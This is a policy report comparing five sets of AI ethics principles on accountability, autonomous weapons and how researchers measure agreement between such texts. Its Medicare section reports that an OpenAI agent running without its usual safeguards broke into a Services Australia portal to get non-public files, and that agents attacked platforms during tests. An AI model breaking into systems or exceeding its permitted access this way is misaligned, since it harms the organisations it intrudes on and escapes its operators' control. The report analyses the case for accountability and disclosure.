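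| Google, 2025 | Google | Not stated | Alignment with user goals, social responsibility and law | Not stated |
| Asilomar principles | Designers and builders of advanced AI | A "competent human authority", for judicial decisions only | Moral implications of use, misuse and actions | Not stated |

The OECD went furthest in dividing responsibility between several parties. It holds AI actors accountable according to their roles and the context, and their duty to manage risks also depends on "their ability to act". The airline could argue that the developer, who could have trained or monitored the agent differently, should bear more responsibility than the customer, who could only have switched it off. But the developer and the customer can also blame each other. The EU experts tried to prevent this by asking that whoever is accountable for a decision be identifiable.

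The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence wanted developers to make systems "more traceable, auditable and accountable". A system cannot answer to anyone, so the academy presumably meant that people should be able to hold its makers to account. Under another principle, "Be Responsible", researchers and developers should consider the risks of their products and take "concrete actions" to reduce them. This is mainly a duty to be careful beforehand, and the academy wrote much less about what developers owe people afterwards.

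The Asilomar principle on responsibility describes designers and builders of advanced AI as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use, misuse and "actions". Being a stakeholder in those implications is much weaker than being accountable for them. However, including the "actions" of AI systems was farsighted in 2017, when few systems did much on their own.

### Explanation, records and appeal

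The EU guidelines include a principle of explicability partly because people cannot properly contest a decision without information about how it was made. Suppose a letting agency uses AI to screen tenants and rejects a woman because her score is too low. If that is all she knows, she can only complain that the result is unfair. If the agency tells her that the system found an unpaid debt from 2023, she can show that the debt belongs to someone with the same name.

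A regulator investigating how many other applicants the system had confused with strangers would want the agency's data, its logs and the version of the model it was using. The OECD calls this traceability, and its purpose is to allow "analysis of the AI system's outputs and responses to inquiry". The EU experts also wanted internal or external auditors to be able to assess a system's algorithms, data and design, though companies would not always have to publish their trade secrets. Because some models are too opaque to explain, the experts thought traceability and auditing might have to replace explanations. That may satisfy a regulator, but it gives the rejected tenant little basis for challenging the decision.

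Auditability is also easier to achieve than an audit. A company can keep excellent logs that nobody outside ever asks to see. (Outside auditors for AI companies are a fairly recent development.)

An explanation is of limited use unless someone has to reconsider the decision. Google promised both explanations and appeal in 2018 but has since dropped that promise. The OECD wants people harmed by an AI system to have enough information to challenge its output, but does not specify who should hear the challenge. The EU guidelines add that redress should be adequate and accessible, so a successful challenge ought to lead to a remedy. The Asilomar list refers most clearly to an outside examiner, but only for judicial decisions.

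### The Medicare portal breach

A breach in Australia is a harder test, because the affected organisation did not know it had happened. On 19 June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public files.

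The portal mostly holds aggregate figures for researchers. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes it as containing private information, but neither OpenAI nor the government reported evidence that the agent had reached personal records.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
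| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It had started looking for misbehaviour after its agents attacked several platforms during tests in July, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026).

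*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese criticised both the delay and OpenAI's use of a general government mailbox. The address was in fact Services Australia's address for security tip-offs from the public, so OpenAI's choice was less careless than it sounds. But that mailbox is meant for outsiders who have noticed a flaw, whereas OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had exploited one.

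### What the five texts would have required

None of the five documents was binding on OpenAI. The OECD and Beijing texts come closest to covering it, because they address AI actors and developers in general. The table treats each document as if it had applied, and Google's principles as if Google had run the agent.

| Document | Records | Notice | Explanation | Redress | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
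| EU guidelines | Traceable and auditable | Reporting of negative impacts; no deadline | Suited to the agency | "Adequate" and accessible | OpenAI, as developer, deployer and user |
| OECD principles | Traceable data, processes and decisions | Awareness of "interactions with AI systems" | Enough to challenge an output | None | OpenAI, as an AI actor |
| Beijing principles | Traceable and auditable | Informed consent | General "explainability" | Withdrawal of data or service, for users | Mainly OpenAI's researchers and developers |
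| Google, 2018 | None specified | None | "Relevant explanations" | Appeal | Google |
| Google, 2025 | None specified | None | None | Feedback only | Google |
| Asilomar principles | Enough to find the cause of harm | None | The cause of harm | None | Nobody named; designers share moral responsibility |

OpenAI's records would have roughly met the OECD's clause on traceability and the Asilomar principle on failure transparency. OpenAI could reconstruct an incident from nearly two months earlier, including which files the agent had read and the small test file it had created on the server. But Services Australia had not noticed the breach and so could not ask about it, which meant the records were of no use to it until OpenAI chose to write.

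The texts are weakest on notice, which mattered most here. The OECD wants AI actors to make stakeholders aware when they are interacting with an AI system, and it defines stakeholders as everyone AI affects, "directly or indirectly". Read literally, this means OpenAI should have told Services Australia that an AI agent was using its portal. But the OECD was probably thinking of chatbots and workplace software, and it set no time limit. The European Commission's summary of the EU guidelines has a similar clause, but it is about "humans" being aware, and no human was dealing with the agent when it broke into the server before dawn.

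The EU experts' clause on reporting negative impacts fits the case better. It calls for organisations to be able to report on what led to an outcome and respond to the consequences. It also calls for protection for whistleblowers, trade unions and others who raise concerns, which might have brought the breach to light sooner if somebody at OpenAI had been worried about it. But the clause has no deadline either, so OpenAI could have claimed that its email of 10 September complied.

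Taken literally, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's principle on informed consent is the strictest of all. It would have ruled out the break-in, because Services Australia had an interest in the security of its own server and would never have consented. But the principle doesn't cover what a developer should do after violating it.

Google's old promise of an appeal doesn't fit this case well, because the agent had made no decision that Services Australia could ask anyone to reverse. The "due diligence" in Google's current text might have been more useful, since a reviewer could have asked before the run why an agent without its usual safeguards had access to the open internet. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that a company can prevent such hacks simply by disconnecting the computer. Disconnecting it would have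 made this agent's online research impossible, but OpenAI could presumably have restricted what the agent could do online.

Only the EU guidelines clearly entitle the agency to redress, which could cover the cost of investigating and repairing the portal. OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence in its first email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it would take accountability partly by helping Australia develop ways to identify and disclose such incidents. These are useful offers from a company that knows more about its agents than any government does, but OpenAI decided for itself what it owed and when.

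None of the five documents names a regulator, tribunal or review board to hear complaints, and none sets a penalty. The OECD's committee reviews only governments, and the EU's fines come from the AI Act, not the guidelines. If OpenAI had adopted all five documents and still waited until September, Services Australia could have accused it of breaking several principles but would have had no designated body to complain to.

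### Whether existing law fills the gap

Defenders of soft law can reply that the documents do not need to name a regulator or a penalty because national law already supplies both. Under ordinary liability law, victims can sue a company for compensation when its carelessness causes damage. Data protection law has its own regulators. The OECD notes in its preamble that existing frameworks on consumer protection, personal data and other matters already apply to AI, though some may need reassessment. Dozens of governments with different legal systems would also have struggled to agree on a single enforcement body.

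Australia, which adheres to the OECD principles, took much the same view two months before the breach. Its reply to a parliamentary inquiry, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), described "established laws" as the foundation for dealing with AI risks. The law professor Zephyr Teachout makes the argument more combatively about OpenAI in general. She told Marcus (2026), in *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?*, that too many people treat evidence of lawbreaking as beyond the reach of current law. She thinks the authorities should investigate as they would after a car crash, without waiting for newspapers to publish all the evidence.

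The Medicare case shows how much depends on which law one tries:

- **Criminal law.** Unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence in Australia. But Blaine Hattie, a lawyer who spoke to Information Age, called AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences. An agent cannot have intent in law, so a prosecutor would have to prove the intention or knowledge of the company behind it. Hattie thought this would be very difficult if the agent did something its operator had neither directed nor foreseen.
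- **Data protection law.** The law firm JWS (2024) explains that organisations under Australia's Privacy Act must assess a suspected data breach within 30 days and notify the regulator and affected individuals as soon as practicable. This applies to personal information, which the agent apparently did not reach. Even if it had, the duty would have fallen on Services Australia as the holder of the data, and Services Australia knew nothing about the breach.
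- **Cyber security law.** A reporting duty in the Cyber Security Bill 2024 covers victims who pay a ransom, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2*. OpenAI was not the victim and nobody paid a ransom.
- **Liability law.** Services Australia could try to recover its costs, but it would have to prove a loss, and Albanese called the direct effects minor. It also could not have sued anyone before it learned whose agent was responsible.

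Extending the data protection rule to OpenAI might not have helped much. The company sent its email 29 days after the date by which it had recorded the breach, so it could have argued that it was still within the 30 days allowed for an assessment.

The defenders are right that Australia had institutions OpenAI could answer to. The company agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee on AI, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). The prime minister's department also investigated, and its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's later engagement constructive but the "initial timeliness and method of disclosure" inadequate. But all of this happened after OpenAI had reported the breach, and none of the laws above clearly required it to report.

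The government has since decided that existing law is not enough. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for not reporting cybersecurity incidents to it "rapidly". When journalists asked Albanese in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

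One recommendation is to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models do harm. Prosecutors would have to show that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, which avoids much of the difficulty of proving intent that Hattie described.

A short notification deadline, counted from when a company discovered an incident, could have removed most of the 29 days before OpenAI's email, but not the 54 days before that. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told Coker that the slow detection was the main lesson of the case, and recommended monitoring agents while they run. The proposed offence might encourage such monitoring if courts come to regard it as a reasonable step.

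## What the five documents say about weapons and military use

The five documents differ more on weapons than on any other subject. The Asilomar principles oppose an arms race in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. For several years Google promised not to build any weapons, and the OECD principles do not address the subject.

### Four positions that are easy to confuse

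Suppose a defence ministry asks a company for one of two drones. With the first, a pilot approves every strike. The second searches an area by itself and attacks whatever its software identifies as an enemy vehicle. The table shows how people holding four different positions would respond.

| Position | Drone with a pilot | Drone that picks its own targets | Closest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose an arms race | No objection | Objects if rival armies are competing to acquire it | Asilomar principles |
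| Refuse to build weapons | Refuses | Refuses | Google, 2018 |
| Require human control over force | Accepts | Refuses | EU guidelines, as a "critical concern" |
| Leave the military out of scope | No answer | No answer | OECD principles |

The Asilomar principle is a single sentence: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It leaves open whether any army should have such weapons. Two countries that agreed to own no more than 1,000 autonomous drones each would have avoided a race. The Future of Life Institute went further in an open letter it published in 2015, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In 2018 it published a pledge whose signatories promised not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis signed both, so the milder wording of the 2017 principle may be partly due to the 90% rule.

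Google's 2018 exclusion, which it dropped in 2025, covered weapons with a human pilot as well as autonomous ones.

The EU experts listed lethal autonomous weapons among their critical concerns, alongside the tracking and scoring of individuals, according to Legal Futures' *Ethical impacts from AI "unimaginable", says EU think tank*. In the final text they warned of an arms race and of military situations in which "human control is almost entirely relinquished". None of their seven requirements is about weapons, but they did support a much firmer European Parliament resolution of September 2018. That resolution called for international negotiations on a binding prohibition and passed by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call*. After the dispute over red lines, the group may have found it easier to endorse the Parliament's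 call for a ban than to write its own.

The Beijing principles don't fit any row of the table. Their English text states that AI "should not be used to against, utilize or harm human beings", which China Daily put more clearly as "counter, use, or harm people". Read literally, this would rule out both drones and most other weapons containing AI. But the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence did not mention weapons or armies, and it is hard to believe that it meant to disarm China's army. Its warning about a "malicious AI race" could refer to companies as easily as to armies.

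"Human control" can mean different things. Under the EU experts' three forms of oversight, a person might approve each strike, watch the drone and call off attacks, or only decide whether to launch it. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each target. Two governments can therefore both support human control and disagree about whether the second drone is under it.

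### Why the governments' texts leave out armies

The OECD's founding convention gives it the job of promoting economic growth, employment and trade. Defence is outside that remit, and many OECD members cooperate on defence through NATO, which adopted its own principles for military AI in 2021. Leaving out weapons probably also made the OECD principles easier to sign for countries as different as the United States, which has the world's largest military budget, and Costa Rica, which has no army.

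The OECD principles have no exclusion for military systems, so a government could apply them to its army. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the supplier is a company or a state. Under the EU treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and decisions on common defence normally need unanimity. Recital 24 of the Act says that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

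The word "exclusively" limits the exception. The Act does not apply to software that an army buys to recognise people in drone footage, but it does apply if the police later use that software to watch a demonstration, and the police must then make sure the software complies. A company that sells one product to both armies and civilian customers also has to follow the Act.

The EU has some influence over weapons through its budget. The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes against people. It exempts early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The EU experts left this kind of binding red line out of their guidelines. The rule applies only to money from the fund, so a member state can still develop such a weapon with its own money.

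### What China would ban

China has said that it supports a ban, and journalists sometimes report this without the definition that goes with it. In April 2018 its delegation at the UN talks in Geneva said that it wanted a short protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not propose to ban their development. In a working paper that month, it listed the basic features of the weapons it had in mind:

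- The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions and the target.
- It can learn by itself and expand its abilities beyond what people expected.

The ban apparently covers only weapons with all five features. The drone that picks its own targets would not be banned if it had an off switch or attacked only vehicles. In a second paper, in 2022, China called weapons with the five features "unacceptable" and others "acceptable". The acceptable ones may be highly autonomous as long as they comply with the laws of war and people can suspend them at any time.

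This ban is very narrow. International humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, already prohibits weapons that cannot distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop. China could support the treaty it described and still field large numbers of autonomous drones. But a narrow treaty is easier to agree on than a broad one, and governments could widen it later. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden also agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

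China's diplomats proposed a definition that would leave most autonomous weapons legal, but a year later the Beijing academy opposed using AI to harm people. The academy's text therefore does not indicate the government's position on weapons.

### The UN votes and the Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has 128 parties, and its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. The latest protocol dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). In 2019 the parties adopted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons, including one that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. Like the five documents, the principles are not legally binding.

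The UN General Assembly can recommend negotiations but cannot impose a treaty. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to begin negotiating "an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. According to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, the vote on a 2024 resolution was 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea were opposed. Support has hardly changed since then, but the United States is now opposed.

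These votes overstate the support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower figure, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the 98 include states that are only open to negotiating a binding instrument. If all 98 belong to the CCW, they are still a large majority of its members.

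A majority is not enough, since the CCW decides by consensus. Before its review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates then weakened the text:

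| Date | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

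Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but other reports broadly support his account. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) also attributes the weak outcome to Russian opposition and lists the United States and Israel among the opponents of binding rules.

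An expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than the effort spent on it suggests, because Russia could have blocked a protocol in 2028 even under the stronger wording. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because the drafters are no longer instructed to include any.

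Some observers and former officers told Reuters that states should consider a process outside the CCW. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Such treaties can still discourage the use of a weapon, but members may leave when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states recently left the landmine treaty because of the danger from Russia.

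### The military AI summits

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in 2023. At these summits, governments agree on voluntary texts that cover all military uses of AI, including logistics and intelligence.

| Summit | Text | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 governments, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60, including the United States but not China |
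| A Coruña, February 2026 | Declaration on military AI | 35 of the 85 countries attending, without the United States or China |

Russia signed none of these. The United States launched its own political declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 governments joined it.

At the 2026 review conference, the United States argued for voluntary norms instead of a treaty, according to JURIST. But the United States declined a voluntary text at A Coruña, which weakens the usual argument that major powers will accept voluntary norms when they would refuse binding ones.

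### The arguments for and against a ban

Much of the case for a ban rests on two rules of humanitarian law. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch (2016) argues that distinction is difficult for a machine because fighters often hide their identity, and that proportionality is harder still. It quotes a critic who has no doubt that a weapon could be programmed to do part of this calculation. If a drone finds a rocket launcher parked beside a school, software might estimate how many children are inside. But the value of destroying the launcher depends on what the enemy plans to do with it that afternoon, and a commander may have information about this that the drone lacks.

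Supporters also make an argument that would still apply if the software improved. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called weapons that could target and attack people by themselves "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable", as Human Rights Watch notes in its survey of 97 countries' positions. On this view, any decision to kill should be made by a person, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Another concern is responsibility. If an autonomous drone kills civilians in a way that neither its programmer nor its commander foresaw, a court may struggle to convict anyone, for much the same reason that Australian prosecutors would struggle with OpenAI's agent.

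Opponents point to military need. The US Congressional Research Service (2021) explains that autonomous weapons could operate where an enemy has cut or jammed communications. A drone that needs a pilot's approval is useless there. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who contributed to a collection of papers published by the United Nations, has long argued that machines might eventually protect civilians better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't panic or seek revenge, and it can hold its fire at the risk of its own destruction. Russia objects that humanitarian law already governs these weapons. Most governments at the conference replied that the law's drafters did not have automated targeting in mind.

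Two practical objections are harder to answer. Since about 1980, ships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because a crew may have only seconds to react. These guns are autonomous weapons under the usual definition, and few people want to ban them. Compliance is also difficult to check. The two drones in the earlier example could be physically identical, with a software setting deciding whether the pilot's approval is necessary, and an inspector who checked the setting would not know whether it was changed afterwards. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* reports that the United States, Russia and others each justify their programmes by the need to stop rivals gaining an advantage. A government that reasons this way will not give up a useful weapon unless there is some way to detect cheating.

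Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they can operate. This deals with the problem of the ships' guns and is easier to defend than a ban on all autonomous weapons, but it does not solve the problem of how to check compliance. The best precedent is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which has no inspections and which governments adopted before armies used the lasers widely. But blinding lasers were much less useful to armies than autonomous drones are, so armies lost little by giving them up.

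Delay also helps those who do not want a treaty, because a ban will be harder to negotiate the more armies depend on drones that strike independently. According to ABC News, activists say that armies have already used such drones in a few conflicts, though not widely. Public opinion seems to favour acting sooner. Løvold cites a 2026 poll in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons, though the poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one.

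### Whether weapons belong in general AI principles

General AI principles are a poor place for a ban on AI weapons. The laws of war permit some killing, but a rule against harming people, like the one in the Beijing principles, would forbid a lawful attack on an invading tank as well as a massacre. A workable rule has to specify kinds of target and degrees of control, and the people who write it need authority over armies. The ICRC's *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) assigns this task to governments in its title.

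The argument is weaker for principles that a company writes for itself. Google could decide what to sell without a treaty, and its 2018 exclusion of weapons was clear enough for employees to cite against their managers. Much military AI also begins as a civilian product. For an engineer whose image recognition software could end up in a drone, the OECD principles contain only general clauses on rights and misuse. The OECD could have asked developers to consider military customers without making defence policy.

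Armies have adopted much of the civilian vocabulary. In February 2020 the US Defense Department announced that its AI would be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The OECD added a similar clause to its principles in 2024. A drone that picks its own targets could meet all five conditions if its makers tested it thoroughly and its operators could switch it off.

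## How researchers have measured agreement between AI ethics documents

Companies, governments and armies now use much of the same vocabulary for AI ethics, and researchers have tried to measure how far they agree. Most of these researchers use a method called coding. They choose a set of documents and a list of themes, then decide which words or ideas count towards each theme. Someone reads every document and marks the themes it contains. In more careful studies, a second person codes at least some of the documents again, because two readers often disagree.

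The level of agreement researchers report depends on their rule for matching statements to principles. Suppose a bank promises that customers can appeal against automated decisions. One researcher might count this as fairness and another as accountability, while a third might ignore it because the bank used neither word. All three rules are reasonable, but only the first would count the promise towards agreement on fairness.

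### Eleven themes in 84 documents

The best-known count is in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who searched online collections and the web until 23 April 2019 and found 84 documents. Two reviewers coded these independently and arrived at 11 themes, each made up of one or more narrower codes.

| Theme | Documents | Share | Codes in the theme |
|---|---|---|---|
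| Transparency | 73 | 87% | 8 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | 16 |
| Non-maleficence (doing no harm) | 60 | 71% | 9 |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | 4 |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% | 2 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | 49% | 6 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | 7 |
| Trust | 28 | 33% | 1 |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | 4 |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | 1 |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | 3 |

Five themes appear in more than half of the documents, but none appears in all of them. Jobin and colleagues called this an emerging convergence.

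A theme that covers many codes can score highly even if no single idea appears in most of the documents. A document counts towards justice and fairness if it contains any of 16 codes, including diversity, accessibility and redress, but it counts towards dignity only if it mentions dignity. Suppose each code appeared in 10% of documents, independently of the others. About 81% of documents would then contain at least one of the 16 codes (1 − 0.9¹⁶) and count towards justice and fairness, coincidentally the same share as in the table, while only 10% would count towards dignity. The example is simplified, since real codes are not independent and fairness is surely a more common concern than dignity.

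Jobin and colleagues reported that documents differ in how they interpret each theme, why they consider it important, whom it concerns and how to put it into practice. On transparency, some documents want organisations to disclose source code, while others want them to disclose a system's limitations or who has invested in it. Data protection authorities and nonprofits mostly proposed audits, whereas companies preferred technical solutions. Some aims also conflict. Developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, which is hard to combine with giving people more control over their data.

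Ienca and Vayena's *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2020), a follow-up for the Council of Europe, covered 116 documents and found the same five themes in more than half of them. Transparency again appeared in 87% of the documents, and privacy had risen to 64%. These results only weakly confirm the first study, because Ienca and Vayena reused its themes and used its list of documents as one of their sources.

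Neither study covers all five documents compared here. The first includes the Asilomar principles, Google's principles and the EU guidelines, but its search ended a month before the OECD and Beijing principles came out. The second excludes intergovernmental and supranational organisations, including the OECD.

### Twenty cells from Hagendorff's table

Hagendorff covered all five documents in a table of 22 themes. He marked a theme only if a document discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph. For texts so short that they contain only brief mentions, a brief mention was enough. He does not report using a second coder.

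The table below shows how he coded the five documents for fairness, safety, accountability and weapons, using his own labels. An asterisk marks a cell that is open to dispute.

| Document | Fairness, non-discrimination, justice | Safety, cybersecurity | Accountability | Dual-use problem, military, AI arms race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles | Yes* | Yes | Yes* | Yes |
| Google's principles, 2018 | Yes | Yes | No* | Yes |
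| EU guidelines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No* |
| OECD principles | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Beijing principles | Yes | Yes | Yes | No* |

These marks come from the 2019 version of his paper. The version he published in 2020 adds one document, and none of these four themes gained more than one mark, so he probably left the 20 cells unchanged.

Two of the cells look like plain mistakes. Google's fourth objective in 2018 had the heading "Be accountable to people", yet Hagendorff left accountability blank. He also left the military theme blank for the EU, although the experts wrote a passage on autonomous weapons. The version of the EU text does not explain this. His reference list describes a working document for consultation, so he used the draft of December 2018, but the draft has a separate entry on autonomous weapons too. (The word count he gives for the EU guidelines is therefore the draft's.)

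The other three cells depend on how one reads Hagendorff's labels. The Beijing principles mention a "malicious AI race", which may or may not mean an arms race. The Asilomar list has no clause on discrimination, but the label includes "justice", so he may have counted the principles on sharing AI's benefits. He also marked the list for accountability, although it only calls designers "stakeholders" in the moral implications of what they build.

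Five of the 20 cells are therefore open to dispute. If Hagendorff had decided all five the other way, three marks would have been added and two removed, so the total would have risen only from 16 to 17. Accountability would still have had four marks out of five, but with Google's in place of Asilomar's. Weapons would have gone from two marks to four.

The four themes may not be representative of such a large table, but the 2019 version has odd cells elsewhere too. The EU has no mark for "common good, sustainability, well-being", although the first principle in the draft was to do good. The OECD has no mark for explainability, which appears in the heading of one of its principles.

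Two documents can also correctly receive the same mark while taking different positions. Asilomar and Google both have a mark for the military theme, but the Asilomar participants opposed an arms race, while Google refused to build weapons at all. A company that promised to supply weapons would have received the same mark.

Google's 2025 text would lose its mark for weapons but keep those for safety and fairness, even though Google has dropped its list of sensitive characteristics. Accountability is harder to code. Google removed the heading but still promises oversight, due diligence and feedback, so only a generous coder would mark it. Even a strict coder updating Hagendorff's table would record only one loss, for weapons, because Hagendorff never gave Google the mark for accountability.

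Hagendorff's classification of organisations also affects his results. He found that guidelines from industry cover 9.1 themes on average and those from science 10.8. But he counted two editions of a long text by IEEE, the engineers' association, as industry documents, and they cover 14 and 18 themes. Without them, the industry average would be 6.8.

### The guidelines that did mention existential risk

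In 2019 Hagendorff wrote, incorrectly, that none of the guidelines discusses "the danger of a malevolent AGI [artificial general intelligence] or existential threats". One of the Asilomar principles is about "catastrophic or existential risks", and the last Beijing principle calls for research into the risks of AGI and superintelligence. The draft EU guidelines had an entry on longer-term risks. The OpenAI Charter, which was also in his sample, is mostly about making AGI safe and beneficial.

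Before publishing the paper in 2020, Hagendorff removed his flat statement about existential threats and acknowledged that many AI researchers take them seriously. But he still wrote that the guidelines do not discuss AGI, and he considered the omission justified because the technology was "purely speculative". None of his 22 themes concerns long-term risk, so his table had no place to record the passages that contradict his claim.

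Later reviews repeated the claim. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) lists among his findings that AGI "is not discussed". *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) says in its summary of his conclusions that long-term risks are not discussed. Both studies had their own samples, and checking the Asilomar list would have been enough to show that he was wrong.

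### Three documents and five principles from bioethics

Morley and colleagues used a table to match the EU, OECD and Beijing texts to the AI4People project's five principles, rather than counting themes. The principles are beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability, and the first four come from medical ethics. They concluded that agreement on the basics was no longer limited to the West, and that the Beijing principles bear a "remarkable similarity" to the common framework.

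The similarity is partly a result of what they compared. Their table includes six of the Beijing text's seven principles on research and development, but none of its principles on use and governance, which contain some of the academy's less familiar ideas, such as caution about AI that threatens employment. The table also omits what the academy wrote about superintelligence.

Some of the matches are also loose. The OECD's principle of "human-centred values and fairness" appears twice, once for autonomy and once for justice. The EU's "respect for human autonomy" is listed beside beneficence, while the space beside autonomy is empty. This may be a mistake, but the EU no longer had a principle that matched beneficence, because its experts had dropped their principle of doing good.

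Morley and colleagues called the consensus "fragile", partly because anyone can abandon a voluntary principle. They also pointed out that each set of principles has gaps and that the terminology varies slightly. Nobody can therefore be sure that two documents mean the same thing, and this uncertainty also applies to their own table.

### Larger samples and smaller categories

Corrêa and colleagues object to choosing documents for their fame. They argue that a study of whether the world agrees should include as many points of view as possible. Their objection also applies to comparisons of five famous texts, such as this report.

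One study sampled 200 documents from 37 countries. Team members each coded a share, and one person then reviewed all the coding to keep it consistent. The team found 17 principles and published its data, which it says earlier researchers had not done. According to a summary in *The fragmentation of responsible AI* (Guy, Cox and colleagues, 2026), transparency was the most common principle, and five others appeared in more than half of the documents.

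Guy and colleagues doubt that such results show a consensus. They argue that earlier researchers created some of the agreement by combining different terms under headings they chose. To avoid this, they counted 31 principles separately, including fairness, bias, inclusion and accessibility. They coded 80 documents that were current in the UK in May 2024, from 66 organisations in eight sectors.

Transparency was again the most common principle, appearing in 61 documents. Only four mentioned the displacement of workers. Sectors differed widely. Safety appeared in 81% of documents from governments and intergovernmental organisations but only 20% of those from universities. Fifteen of the 16 governmental documents mentioned inclusion or diversity, but technology companies mentioned it much less often.

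These figures are approximate. A third coder repeated the work on 13 documents and matched the original coding 73% of the time. With 31 principles per document, the two codings differed on about 109 of 403 judgements. Guy and colleagues consider this a good score for such complex documents, but two people coding by coin toss would match about half the time. Some sectors also have very few documents, with only four from health. The gap between governments and universities on safety is probably too wide to be a coding error, though smaller gaps could be.

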